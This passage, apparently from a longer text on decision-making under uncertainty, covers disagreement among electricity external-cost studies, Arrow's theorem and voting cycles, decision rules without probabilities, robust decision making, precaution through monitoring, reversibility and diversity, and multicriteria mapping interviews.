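| Coal | 36 | 0.004 | 67.72 | 6.38 | 14.01 |
| Oil | 20 | 0.03 | 39.93 | 9.11 | 12.32 |
| Gas | 31 | 0.003 | 13.22 | 2.62 | 4.61 |
| Nuclear | 21 | 0.0003 | 64.45 | 0.81 | 7.12 |
| Biomass | 22 | 0 | 22.09 | 2.68 | 4.95 |
| Hydro | 16 | 0 | 26.26 | 0.32 | 3.36 |
| Solar | 11 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Wind | 18 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

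The highest estimate of coal's external cost is about 17,000 times the lowest. At the time, electricity from the cheapest new power plants cost between 2.5 and 7 cents to generate, so a government could have found one study in which coal's external cost was trivial and another in which it was about ten times the generating cost or more.

Stirling and colleagues stress that the ranges overlap, so choosing different studies produces different rankings. For example, coal's lowest estimate is well below wind's highest. They attribute the variation to many causes, mostly hidden, and argue that no small group of factors explains all of it. They also report a similar spread among twelve advisers on genetically modified crops.

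The overlap exaggerates how unstable the rankings are, though. A study that leaves out global warming will tend to give low figures for every fuel, so it makes little sense to compare its figure for coal with another study's figure for wind. The test requires comparing the options under the same framing, which means within each study.

Sundqvist and Soderholm give separate figures for about forty of the studies, and ten of those price both coal and wind. In nine of the ten, the highest figure for wind is below the lowest figure for coal. The exception is an American study from 1982, which put coal between 0.06 and 44.07 cents and wind between 0 and 0.25 cents.

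Coal and nuclear power are harder to rank. Of the twelve studies that price both, seven put nuclear's entire range below coal's, and in the other five the ranges overlap. Olav Hohmeyer's 1988 German study, which grouped the fossil fuels together, put nuclear's entire range above theirs.

In the survey, coal has higher external costs than wind under nearly every framing, but whether it has higher external costs than nuclear depends on the framing. The ranking of coal and wind could still be wrong if all the studies ignored the same harm. It also covers only external costs, which leaves out matters such as wind's variable output. Sundqvist and Soderholm tentatively conclude that coal and oil have the highest external costs and that wind, solar and hydro tend to have the lowest. They report that this pattern remains after statistical adjustments for method, income and how much of the fuel cycle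 a study covered.

### Framing, place and date

Some of the spread comes from real differences between power plants, not from framing. Coal plants do more harm near a city than in a desert, and old ones are dirtier than new ones. One British study assumed that an old coal plant emits nearly twelve times as much of one air pollutant per unit of electricity as a new one. An appraisal's results should show these differences.

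Comparing German studies holds the country and period roughly constant. In 1988, Hohmeyer put nuclear power's external cost at 7.17 to 14.89 cents. A few years later, Rainer Friedrich and colleagues put it at 0.03 to 0.56 cents, so Hohmeyer's lowest figure was nearly thirteen times their highest. Hohmeyer had included charges for using up uranium and for public spending on research. These made up more than 80 per cent of his lower estimate, which drops to less than 1.5 cents without them. Sundqvist and Soderholm doubt that either charge should count as an external cost. Testing whether the ranking changes without the depletion charge would require removing it for coal and oil too.

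Hohmeyer and Friedrich also used different methods. Hohmeyer worked from the top down, starting with an estimate of damage for the whole country and dividing it among the sources of pollution. Friedrich worked from the bottom up, tracing pollution from a plant to the people it reaches and putting a value on the harm. Other analysts use abatement costs, valuing a harm by what it costs to prevent it or to comply with the legal limit. Sundqvist found in a statistical analysis that the top-down and abatement methods tend to give higher figures than the bottom-up method. Studies that cover the whole fuel cycle, from mine to waste, also give higher figures than those that cover only generation, and including carbon dioxide makes a significant difference.

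The California Energy Commission's figures make it easier than most to separate the effects of method and place, because the commission applied two methods to the same pollutants in the same districts. In the South Coast district, which includes Los Angeles, fine particles had the highest figure of five pollutants under the damage method, $31.32 per pound, and the lowest under the abatement method, $3.75. Place also mattered, since the damage figure for particles was only $0.37 in the rural North Coast, an 85-fold difference from the South Coast.

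Some differences between methods result from mistakes. Around 1991, American analysts using the abatement method valued sulphur dioxide at about $1,500 to $2,000 a ton, based on the cost of fitting power stations with scrubbers. For most of the period from 1992 to 1997, companies could buy permits to emit a ton for $100 to $200, partly because many plants had found it cheaper to burn low-sulphur coal. With permits at those prices, the higher figure was no longer a reasonable estimate of the lowest cost of cutting sulphur, and an appraiser running the test should have dropped it.

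Other differences are about values, and permit prices cannot correct them. ExternE, a large European Commission project on the external costs of energy, valued carbon dioxide damage at 1.73 cents per kilowatt-hour with a discount rate of 3 per cent and 4.32 cents with a rate of 1 per cent. The project at first gave every death from air pollution the same value. It later counted the years of life lost instead, which cut the values for deaths among the old or ill by up to a hundredfold.

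Even the wording of a survey can involve a judgement about rights. Economists can ask residents how much they would pay to keep a river undammed, or how much compensation they would accept to let the dam go ahead. The second amount is usually much larger. The first question treats the dam builders as entitled to the river, and the second treats the residents as entitled to it.

Nobody has measured how much of the whole spread comes from each of framing, place, technology and date. Sundqvist and Soderholm had no details of method or scope for most of the studies beyond the forty. *Electricity externality studies*, a thesis on the same literature, reports that the choice of method affected the estimates and that statistical analysis did not support the common explanation that most of the differences come from plant location. Failing to find an effect in a small and uneven sample is weak evidence,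 but together with the German and Californian figures, it makes it hard to believe that place and date explain most of the spread.

In a more controlled comparison, Fischer and Morgenstern's *Carbon Abatement Costs* held the policy constant and examined why the main American models still differed by a factor of five on the cost of cutting carbon emissions. That difference is large for a government setting a carbon price, though small compared with the ranges for coal. The paper concentrated on the models' structure and their projections of emissions without the policy.

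### Whether later studies agreed more

The range of ExternE's estimates for Britain widened between its 1995 and 1999 reports, even though the project gave teams in many countries a shared method, which might have been expected to narrow the spread. The bottom-up approach was dominant by the late 1990s.

| Source in Britain | 1995 estimate (US cents) | 1999 estimate (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.98 | 4.06–33.01 |
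| Gas | 0.10 | 0.73–10.21 |
| Wind | 0.11–0.32 | 0.17–0.34 |

The earlier round left out global warming and deaths from long-term exposure to air pollution, and the later one included both. The plants assessed may have differed between rounds, but the figures for wind hardly changed. Coal was worse than wind in both rounds, by a much larger margin in the second. Gas went from slightly better than wind to clearly worse. The wider ranges were an improvement, since the 1995 figures had looked precise only because they left out large and poorly understood harms.

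According to *‘Truer Costs’ in Energy Systems Change* (2016), energy analysts still had not agreed on how to assess the costs of energy systems, and their studies differed in scope, definitions and assumptions. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2018) was more positive. It judged that researchers can identify the external effects of electricity fairly well, often measure them, and sometimes put a price on them, "partially or tentatively". This suggests that researchers have made much more progress on the physical effects than on their value.

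### One data set, many teams

The energy analysts used different data as well as different assumptions. Social scientists have removed the difference in data by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

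The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the players and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with dark skin. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of other variables, such as a player's position or league. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their initial beliefs readily explained the spread.

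Nate Breznau and colleagues reported a larger experiment in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022). They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams produced more than 1,200 statistical models. About a quarter showed a significant negative effect, about a sixth showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no clear effect. The organisers recorded over a hundred decisions the teams made, but these and the teams' characteristics explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the numerical results.

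These experiments are good evidence that competent people working in good faith can reach different answers from the same data. They also suggest that the margin of error in any one study is too small, because it covers chance variation in the data but not the other analyses the researchers might have run.

Critics of both experiments have argued that the disagreement was smaller than it looked. Maya Mathur and colleagues pointed out that nearly all the estimated effects of immigration were very small, whether positive or negative. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the red-card data and traced much of the variation to a loosely worded question. A team that wants to know whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards overall should not adjust for position, while a team looking for prejudice among referees probably should, because defenders receive more red cards than strikers.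 If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, some of the apparent differences in technique were unnoticed differences in how teams framed the question.

The experiments cannot show how much people's values affect an appraisal. Every team received the same measured outcomes, and none had to decide whether a death should count for more than a ruined view, or a death today for more than a death in a century. Better data or a clearer question could bring the red-card teams closer together. The experiments do not show whether either would also help people who disagree about how to value future deaths.

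### Why averaging does not remove the dependence

People often average the results of studies that disagree. This works well when the studies measure the same thing and their errors are independent, as when ten laboratories test samples of the same water, but it works badly when they answer different questions. If one study leaves out climate damage and another includes it, averaging them effectively counts climate damage at half its value, which neither group of analysts intended.

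Averaging also requires more choices, such as whether to use the mean or the median. In Sundqvist and Soderholm's survey, nuclear power is worse than gas on the mean estimate (7.12 cents against 4.61) but better on the median (0.81 against 2.62). A few very high estimates raise the mean, including 64.45 cents from the 1982 American study and 48.86 cents from Hohmeyer's second study ten years later. The order of coal and oil also changes.

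An analyst also has to decide how much weight to give each study. Fifteen of the roughly forty studies that Sundqvist and Soderholm set out in detail are national parts of ExternE's second round. If the analyst weights every study equally, ExternE's shared assumptions are counted fifteen times. To count the project only once, the analyst first has to combine the results for fifteen countries into a single figure.

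Voting on rankings avoids the need to combine numbers, but it has a problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three assessors each give a consistent ranking of options A, B and C. An economist prefers A to B and B to C, a doctor prefers B to C and C to A, and an ecologist prefers C to A and A to B.

The economist and the ecologist prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. The economist and the doctor prefer B to C, so B beats C. The doctor and the ecologist prefer C to A, so C beats A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the group picks, two of the three assessors would prefer the same alternative.

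A chair could break the circle by holding two votes in turn, but then the order of voting decides the result. If the group first votes on A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B. The option held back until the second vote always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can get any result by setting the agenda.

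### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, asked whether a better voting rule could avoid such problems. He published his answer in *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951 and revised it in 1963. In its usual modern form, the theorem concerns rules that take a ranking from each of two or more people, over three or more options, and produce one collective ranking without circles. Arrow set four conditions:

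- The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B.
- The collective order of A and B must depend only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on where anyone places C.
- No one person's preferences may always decide the collective ranking, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting on pairs of options fails because it can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Awarding two points for each person's top choice and one for the next always gives a ranking, sometimes with ties, but fails the third condition.

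Suppose three assessors prefer A to B and B to C, and two others prefer B to C and C to A. If each assessor gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last, B gets seven points, A six and C two, so B comes first. Now the two others move C from second place to last. A gets eight points and B seven, so A comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In an appraisal, news about a minor option can therefore reverse the order of the two main ones.

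The theorem also applies if one analyst ranks the options separately on cost, health and wildlife, with these criteria replacing the three assessors. A single analyst's rankings can therefore form Condorcet's circle, so Stirling and colleagues can use a theorem about voting to criticise expert assessment.

### What the theorem leaves open

Stirling and colleagues cite Arrow's theorem for the claim that, where people disagree about outcomes, analysis alone is "unable to guarantee definitive answers". That is a fair use of it, but they go too far in concluding that reducing such a disagreement to a single scientific picture is "neither rigorous nor rational". Arrow showed that no rule meeting his conditions works for every combination of rankings, but a rule can still work well for the particular combination that appraisers face.

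In the easiest case, everybody agrees. If the economist, the doctor and the ecologist all prefer wind to coal, Arrow's second condition requires the collective ranking to put wind above coal. One option dominates another when it is at least as good under every framing and better under at least one. An appraiser who finds that one option dominates another can report this without combining anybody's values.

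Disagreement can also have a simple pattern. Suppose a government is choosing between a strict, a medium and a lax limit on a pollutant, and each assessor likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Nobody then ranks the medium limit last. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, showed in 1948 that majority voting cannot produce a cycle when preferences follow this pattern, at least with an odd number of voters, and that the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. The economist, the doctor and the ecologist do not fit this pattern, because each of their options is somebody's last choice.

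Circles need not be common, either. If three assessors each picked one of the six possible orders of three options at random, they would produce a circle only once in 18 times. This figure is only a rough guide, because real assessors do not choose at random and deep divisions can make circles more or less likely. Still, it suggests that appraisers should respond to Arrow's theorem by checking for a circle before they report a problem.

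Cost-benefit analysts have a different way out. Arrow's rules use only the order in which people put the options, and ignore how strongly they prefer one to another. Scores can record that strength. The three assessors in Condorcet's example might score the options out of ten like this:

| Option | Economist | Doctor | Ecologist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
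| C | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The circle is gone, and C now ranks first, followed by B and then A. But suppose the economist objects that the options differ far more in cost than in their effects on health or wildlife, so her scores should count double. The totals become 23 for A, 22 for B and 19 for C, which reverses the order even though nobody has changed their mind about any option. The scores alone don't show whether a point from the economist is worth the same as a point from the doctor.

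Scores therefore avoid Arrow's result only if people agree on the scales and the weights. Sometimes they do, as when a hospital buys scanners out of one budget under published rules for comparing cost with waiting times. The hospital can then add up the scores and defend the total. Cost-benefit analysts try to do the same for a whole society by using money as the common scale, but people still dispute much of that scale, including discount rates, years of life and compensation.

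Even without agreed weights, appraisers can sometimes shorten the list. Suppose the economist gives a fourth option 5, the doctor gives it 8 and the ecologist gives it 0. None of them scores it above B, so its total cannot exceed B's under any weights, and the two totals will be equal only if all the weight goes to the ecologist. The appraisers can then drop it and debate the weights only for the remaining options.

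## Choosing methods for uncertainty and ignorance

After appraisers drop the options that lose under any weights, they may still know little about what each remaining option would do. If they lack only the probabilities, they can still calculate a good deal. If the list of outcomes is also incomplete, calculation helps much less, and they do better to ask how easily people could notice a mistake and recover from it. Disagreement about values needs other methods, such as multicriteria mapping.

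Kutej and Rass, whose review began with about 370 publications, report that analysts often choose a method without saying why, and that probabilistic methods still predominate. Those methods are often the right ones.

### When ordinary risk analysis works

Multiplying outcomes by their probabilities works best for events that happen often and under fairly steady conditions. Stirling (2014), in *Towards innovation democracy*, calls probabilistic tools very powerful where past experience is a reliable guide. For example, a city that records 2,000 injuries a year at road junctions can estimate how many injuries a new crossing design would prevent, build a few of these crossings, and check the estimate against the next year's count. Adding scenarios would cost money and provide little new information.

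A probability much smaller than the record can support is one sign that assessors have stretched the method too far. If an event has a constant yearly probability and has not happened in *n* years, the record rules out only probabilities above about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent level. A type of chemical plant that has run for 300 plant-years without a major release could still have a 1 in 100 chance of one each year. Supporting a figure of 1 in 10,000 from the record alone would take about 30,000 plant-years without a major release. An assessor who quotes that figure from a shorter record is relying on a model, and readers need to know how that model was tested.

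Assessors should also worry if switching to another defensible model changes the answer by more than its stated margin of error, or if their data come from conditions that no longer hold, such as flood records from before farmers cleared a valley's forests. Stirling expects problems wherever a technology or its setting is novel, complex or changing fast, as with nanotechnologies or hormone-disrupting chemicals. He doesn't want assessors to stop calculating in such cases, but writes that under uncertainty, calculation should "serve, not drive" the assessment.

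### Intervals, sensitivity and scenarios

The simplest way to calculate without probabilities is interval analysis. Analysts give each input a lowest and a highest defensible value, and work out the range of results. Suppose a factory's fumes reach between 1,000 and 2,000 people, make between 1 and 10 per cent of them ill, and cost between £2,000 and £4,000 per case. The total damage lies between £20,000 and £800,000. A filter that costs £10,000 is worth buying whatever the true values are, and one that costs £1 million is not. Whether a £200,000 filter is worth buying depends on where the true values lie within their ranges.

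Sensitivity analysis shows which input to study next. Varying the number of people or the cost per case across its range only doubles the damage, but varying the illness rate multiplies it by ten. If a health survey narrowed that rate to between 1 and 2 per cent, the damage could not exceed £160,000, and the £200,000 filter would not be worth buying. A survey that put the rate near 10 per cent would not settle whether to buy it.

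Intervals can mislead when analysts compare options. If fuel prices could move the costs of two plants together by £50 million, the plants' intervals overlap almost completely even when one always costs £5 million more than the other. Analysts avoid this by calculating an interval for the difference between the options. Combining the extremes of several inputs can also make an interval too wide to be useful, because those extremes may never occur together.

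Scenarios deal with that last problem, since each one is a story whose parts have to fit together. In the Ethiopian herding workshop that Stirling and colleagues describe, participants agreed on an objective and made a long list of forces that might affect it over about 20 years. They kept three that were very uncertain and largely beyond the control of Ethiopian herding policy: environmental pressure, involvement in markets, and conflict. They combined the first two into a grid of four scenarios and included conflict in all of them. For each scenario, they wrote a storyline, worked out who would win and lose, and looked for "killer assumptions" that could undermine it. They also found that the official statistics often reflected old ideas about how herding ought to develop, so the exercise showed them which data to collect.

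Four stories cover only a small part of what might happen, though, and readers may take the least dramatic one as the forecast. When different options do best in different stories, a minister also needs a decision rule to choose between them.

### Decision rules without probabilities

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new feed additive that makes cattle grow faster. In the benign case it works as promised, and in the harmful case it damages the animals' fertility. The government can allow a full rollout, allow a staged rollout in a few districts, or hold the additive back and spend the money on better pasture. The table gives each option's net benefit, in hundreds of millions of pounds, and its largest regret.

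| Option | Benign case | Harmful case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 10 | −6 | 8 |
| Staged rollout | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Hold | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The government should again look for dominated options first, but compare the options across cases instead of framings. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that decisions should respect dominance, and says the hard part is choosing among the options that remain. Here all three options remain, and three well-known rules each lead to a different choice.

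*Maximax* means choosing the option whose best possible outcome is highest. The best outcome for full rollout is 10, compared with 6 and 2 for the other options, so a government that follows this rule allows it.

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −6, 1 and 2, so the government holds.

*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what the government gets and the best it could have got in the same case. If the additive is benign, the best result is 10, so the regrets are 0 for full rollout, 4 for staged rollout and 8 for holding. If it is harmful, the best result is 2, and the regrets are 8, 1 and 0. The largest regrets for the three options are therefore 8, 4 and 8, so the government chooses the staged rollout.

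Maximin and minimax regret lead to the same choice only in special cases, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out, though people sometimes confuse them. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate science with economics, says maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so. The feed additive example shows why. Compared with a staged rollout, holding leaves the government 1 better off in the harmful case and 4 worse off in the benign one. That may be a poor trade if the units are money, but it could be a good one if the 1 stood for an incurable disease.

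Minimax regret also has weaknesses. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth option, investing heavily in a rival product that would bring 10 if the additive proves harmful and nothing if it proves benign. The best result in the harmful case rises from 2 to 10, and the largest regrets become 16 for full rollout, 9 for staged rollout, 8 for holding and 10 for the rival. Holding now has the smallest maximum regret, so the government chooses it. Adding the fourth option has changed the government's choice among the original three, even though the government rejected the fourth option itself. A minor option can similarly reverse the order of the main ones when assessors award points by rank.

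The rule also depends heavily on which cases are on the list. Suppose the list also includes a severe case, in which the additive passes into milk and harms people, and that full rollout scores −30 in this case, staged rollout −10 and holding 2. The largest regrets become 32 for full rollout, 12 for staged rollout and 8 for holding, so the government holds again, however unlikely the severe case is. Under this rule, people can therefore block a technology just by getting a sufficiently bad case onto the list, or promote it by keeping that case off.

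Stirling suggests that experts report the results of such rules conditionally. An appraiser could tell the minister that full rollout suits a government aiming for the best possible result, holding off suits one guarding against the worst, and a staged rollout suits one that wants to limit how far its choice could fall short of the best option. The minister then has to choose publicly between those aims.

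### What a probability adds

If the government is willing to assign a probability *p* to the additive being benign, it can compare the options' average results. Full rollout is worth 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 16*p* − 6. Staged rollout is worth 6*p* + (1 − *p*), or 5*p* + 1, and holding is worth 2 whatever happens.

Staged rollout has a higher average than holding when 5*p* + 1 exceeds 2, which means *p* is above 0.2. Full rollout has a higher average than staged rollout when 16*p* − 6 exceeds 5*p* + 1, which means *p* is above 7/11, or about 0.64. So a government that cares only about the average should hold when *p* is below 0.2, stage the rollout when it is between 0.2 and about 0.64, and allow full rollout above that. Staging is the best choice over this wide middle range even though it is never the best in hindsight, since full rollout does better in the benign case and holding does better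 in the harmful one.

Disagreement about *p* matters only if the defensible estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, as they do when they range from 0.1 to 0.3 but not from 0.3 to 0.6. Weighting cases by probability also limits the influence of unlikely ones. The severe case determined the decision under minimax regret, but at a probability of 1 in 1,000 it lowers the average value of full rollout by only about 0.03.

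That is a strong argument for using probabilities wherever some evidence supports them. The argument is weaker if the 1 in 1,000 is a guess, because at 1 in 10 the same severe case would subtract 3 or more.

### Robust decision making

Real choices usually involve many uncertain quantities and far more than two cases. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for such problems. Analysts start with a plan, test it in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. Experts usually work in the reverse order, first agreeing on a forecast and then looking for the plan that suits it.

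Suppose a town uses 80 million litres of water a day and can draw 100 million. Demand might grow by up to 30 per cent, and drought might cut supply by up to 30 per cent. If demand grows by *G* per cent and supply falls by *S* per cent, the town runs short whenever 0.8*G* + *S* is more than 20. With 10 per cent growth, for example, it can lose up to 12 per cent of its supply without running short. Mending leaks that waste 10 million litres a day would raise that limit to 22 per cent. The engineers can defend the repairs without saying how likely a drought is, though the council still has to decide whether the protection is worth the price.

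A plan can also change over time. The council could buy a site for a desalination plant now and start building only if demand passes an agreed level. Maier and colleagues (2016) consider such adaptive strategies a viable alternative to fixed ones, because a plan generally has to remain robust over a long period. They contrast robustness, which is how well a plan performs across many possible futures, with measures such as reliability, which is the probability that it performs acceptably in one "best-guess" future.

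*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines robustness with minimax regret. It assembles 100 model structures from published work, uses them to derive candidate policies, and tests each policy across a range of possible futures. It averages over uncertain quantities within each structure but assigns no probabilities to the structures themselves, because experts have no strong consensus about which is right. It then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The study finds that robustness favours faster cuts in emissions, which is evidence against assuming that uncertainty is always a reason to wait.

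Readers need to be careful with claims that a plan "works in most futures", because the result depends on the range of futures tested. If analysts test the town's original water plan on evenly spaced combinations of growth and drought, each ranging up to 20 per cent, the plan succeeds in about 60 per cent of them. If both range up to 30 per cent, it succeeds in only about 28 per cent, even though the analysts have learned nothing new about the weather. Counting futures treats them all as equally likely, which brings back the probabilities the analysts meant to avoid.

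### When the list itself is incomplete

All these methods start from a list of possible cases. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes decision theory as the study of choice among "known unknowns" rather than "unknown unknowns". Kutej and Rass observe that, under ignorance, analysts cannot meaningfully specify even plausible ranges.

One response to an incomplete list of possible states is to add a residual state for whatever the list omits. Charles Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio applied minimax regret to climate policy by assuming that one of six prominent climate models was correct. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) concedes that nothing justifies this assumption, since researchers have studied many other models with different forecasts, and adds a residual state. This is more honest than treating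 the six models as complete. But anyone who uses a residual state has to assume something about how each option would perform in it, and there is bound to be little evidence for that assumption.

Appraisers can instead compare how well each option would let people cope with a surprise. They can look at monitoring, reversibility, flexibility and diversity, none of which requires them to predict what the surprise will be.

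### Monitoring

Monitoring is useful if a harm leaves signs that somebody would notice in time to act. Scientists at the British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone above their station at Halley since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected chlorofluorocarbons. In 1985 they reported that the springtime ozone layer had thinned dramatically. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors. Monitoring for surprises therefore needs broad, long-running measurements and people willing to take odd readings seriously.

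A lack of evidence of harm is much less reassuring when harm is slow to appear. Cancers caused by asbestos usually appear decades after exposure, so a factory's health records could look good for most of a worker's career. Rare harms can also go unnoticed. If a trial of 3,000 people finds no cases of a side effect, it rules out, at the 95 per cent level, only rates above about 1 in 1,000. A rarer side effect could still injure thousands of people once tens of millions use the product. Stirling therefore advises people to ask how visible evidence of harm would be, and how hard anyone has looked for it, before they cite a lack of it.

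The equipment and staff cost money, often for decades in which nothing happens, and there will be false alarms. A regulator who checks 100 harmless substances with a test that wrongly raises the alarm 5 per cent of the time should expect about five false alarms. Stirling thinks missing a real harm is often the worse error. This is persuasive when people cannot undo the harm, but less so when a false alarm would delay a medicine that patients need now.

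### Reversibility and flexibility

A technology is reversible if people can undo its effects. Where several options have similar advantages and drawbacks, Stirling considers it reasonable to favour the more reversible one. This rule settles only near ties. When the options are further apart, a larger calculation can show what reversibility is worth.

The earlier payoffs for the staged rollout apply if the government keeps it small. Suppose instead that the first districts reveal within a few years whether the additive is harmful. In the benign case, the government expands the rollout and gets 8, which is 2 less than it would get without the delay. In the harmful case, farmers stop using the additive and the result is still 1. Staging is now worth 7*p* + 1 on average, and it is the best choice when *p* is between about 0.14 and 0.78, a wider range than before.

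Now suppose the product is a soil bacterium that nobody can recall once it has spread, so the harmful case is worth −2 even if the government stops the rollout. Staging is then worth 10*p* − 2 and is best only when *p* is between 0.4 and about 0.67, because even a small trial can do harm that the government can't undo.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. It depends on learning something in time and being willing to act on it. If ministers learn nothing from the first districts, or would expand the rollout whatever they learned, the delay achieves nothing and loses 2 in the benign case. The calculation also covers only a harm already on the list. For surprises nobody has thought of, it suggests favouring choices that keep options open, but not how strongly to favour them.

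Flexibility concerns the commitments around a technology, such as factories, contracts, skills and laws. A technology whose effects are reversible can still be inflexible. For example, some researchers have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would fall out within a year or two, so in that sense the effect is reversible. But if greenhouse gases had kept building up in the meantime, a sudden stop would bring rapid warming, and governments might feel unable to end the programme. Stirling singles out deliberate climate control as threatening particularly acute and irreversible lock-in.

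Planners can stay flexible by using smaller units, shorter contracts and equipment that has several uses. Suppose a region can build one large power station for £400 million or four small ones, one after another, for £120 million each. The small stations cost £80 million more if the region needs all four, but building small saves £160 million if demand stalls after two. The small stations therefore cost less on average when the chance of stopping after two is above one in three. Where demand is steady and builders know the technology well, the flexibility may not be worth the extra £80 million. Flexible rules can also deter investors, who may not want to build a factory if the government could withdraw its permission next year.

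### Diversity and how to measure it

The remaining precaution is to support several options at once, so that a single surprise is less likely to make them all fail. This works only if the options would fail for different reasons. A country that grows five varieties of wheat gains little protection if the same fungus can kill all five. Diversity can also encourage learning, and it gives people with irreconcilable interests a chance to pursue different options.

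Stirling grants that diversity is no "free lunch". A government that splits its budget may lose economies of scale, and it will put some money into options that look worse today. He also warns that powerful interests use diversity to defend weak proposals, claiming that "we must do everything". No country can afford everything, so even a diverse portfolio has to leave some options out, and these may well include the weak proposal.

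To compare portfolios, appraisers need to say what makes one more diverse than another. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* describes three properties. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the portfolio is spread across them, and disparity is how much the types differ. Stirling (2007), in *A general framework for analysing diversity in science, technology and society*, argues that each is necessary and none is sufficient alone. His measure combines them:

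*D* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of two options in the portfolio, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Analysts multiply the three numbers for every pair of options and add up the results, counting each pair once.

Two options with equal shares at a distance of 0.2 have a diversity of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. At a distance of 0.9, the diversity is 0.225, more than four times as much. Diversity also falls when the shares are less balanced. If one of the options at a distance of 0.9 has 90 per cent of the portfolio, the diversity is 0.081, which is still higher than the 0.05 for an even split between two similar options.

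Adding an option can lower the diversity that the formula gives. Suppose the two options at a distance of 0.9 are wind and gas, and a government adds coal, which it rates at a distance of 0.2 from gas and 0.9 from wind. With equal thirds, the diversity is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 9, or about 0.222, slightly less than before, because the government has moved money from wind into two fuels that it considers similar. If wind keeps its half and coal and gas share the rest equally, diversity rises to about 0.238. Both results are defensible, but a single number doesn't show which property has changed. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, objects that the measure doesn't settle how to combine variety and balance, and proposes measuring all three properties separately on scales from 0 to 1.

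Whoever does the appraisal sets the distances by choosing the attributes on which to compare the options and how much weight each attribute gets. An official worried about interrupted imports might set the distance between coal and gas at 0.9, because they come from different suppliers by different routes. A climate scientist might set it at 0.2, because both release carbon dioxide. For a country that makes half its electricity from each fuel, the official calculates a diversity of 0.225 and the scientist 0.05. Neither has made a mistake, because they are protecting the country against different surprises.

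Stirling designed the measure to explore such differences of perspective. *Electricity System Diversity in the UK and Japan* (Yoshizawa, Stirling and Suzuki, 2009) takes a multicriteria approach to diversity in the two national systems. Stirling (2010) warns in *Multicriteria diversity analysis*, an article on energy portfolios, that policy analysis of diversity remains open to "special pleading". A company that wants support for its own technology has an incentive to choose attributes that make that technology look different from the others. Appraisers can make this harder by asking several people with different interests to set the distances, and by publishing each person's result.

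## Mapping disagreement with multicriteria mapping

Asking several people to set the distances in a diversity calculation opens up one step of an appraisal. In multicriteria mapping interviews, participants take over most of the other steps too, and an analyst then compares their results. The method suits ambiguity because people who disagree about what counts as a harm can start without agreeing on a list of harms.

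*Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) divides the interview into five steps: choosing options, defining criteria, scoring, weighting and reviewing the result. Participants can return to an earlier step at any time. An interview takes about two hours, or three at most. Researchers also use the method with small groups, and with citizens' panels in a longer process called deliberative mapping.

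### The question, the participants and the options

The research team starts with a question, which the manual calls the focal goal. A city council might ask where to build an incinerator, or how to manage its waste more sustainably. The narrow question is closer to the decision the council has to make, and its options are easy to compare, but people who oppose incinerators can't propose their preferred alternative in response. The broad question allows them to, but its options are very different and therefore harder to compare. Coburn and colleagues favour a goal general enough that people on every side find it reasonable and nobody sees it as biased.

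The team then chooses between a representative sample of people and a wide range of views. A large random sample would show how common each view is, but few projects can afford hundreds of two-hour interviews. A small one can easily miss minority views. If 5 per cent of residents hold a view, a random sample of 20 people has about a 36 per cent chance of including none of them. Coburn and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting for range. The team lists who would gain and lose from each option, makes a special effort to reach marginalised people, and asks each recruit who is missing. The drawback is that head counts mean very little, so if 12 of 20 participants prefer recycling, the team cannot conclude that 60 per cent of the city does.

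Every participant appraises the same core options, which the team defines in advance. Coburn and colleagues admit that this compromises their principle of putting participants "in the driving seat", but the appraisals could not be compared without some common options. A longer list covers more of the debate but leaves less time to think about each option. They suggest no more than six for participants who are not specialists, though a Kenyan project on maize farming used nine.

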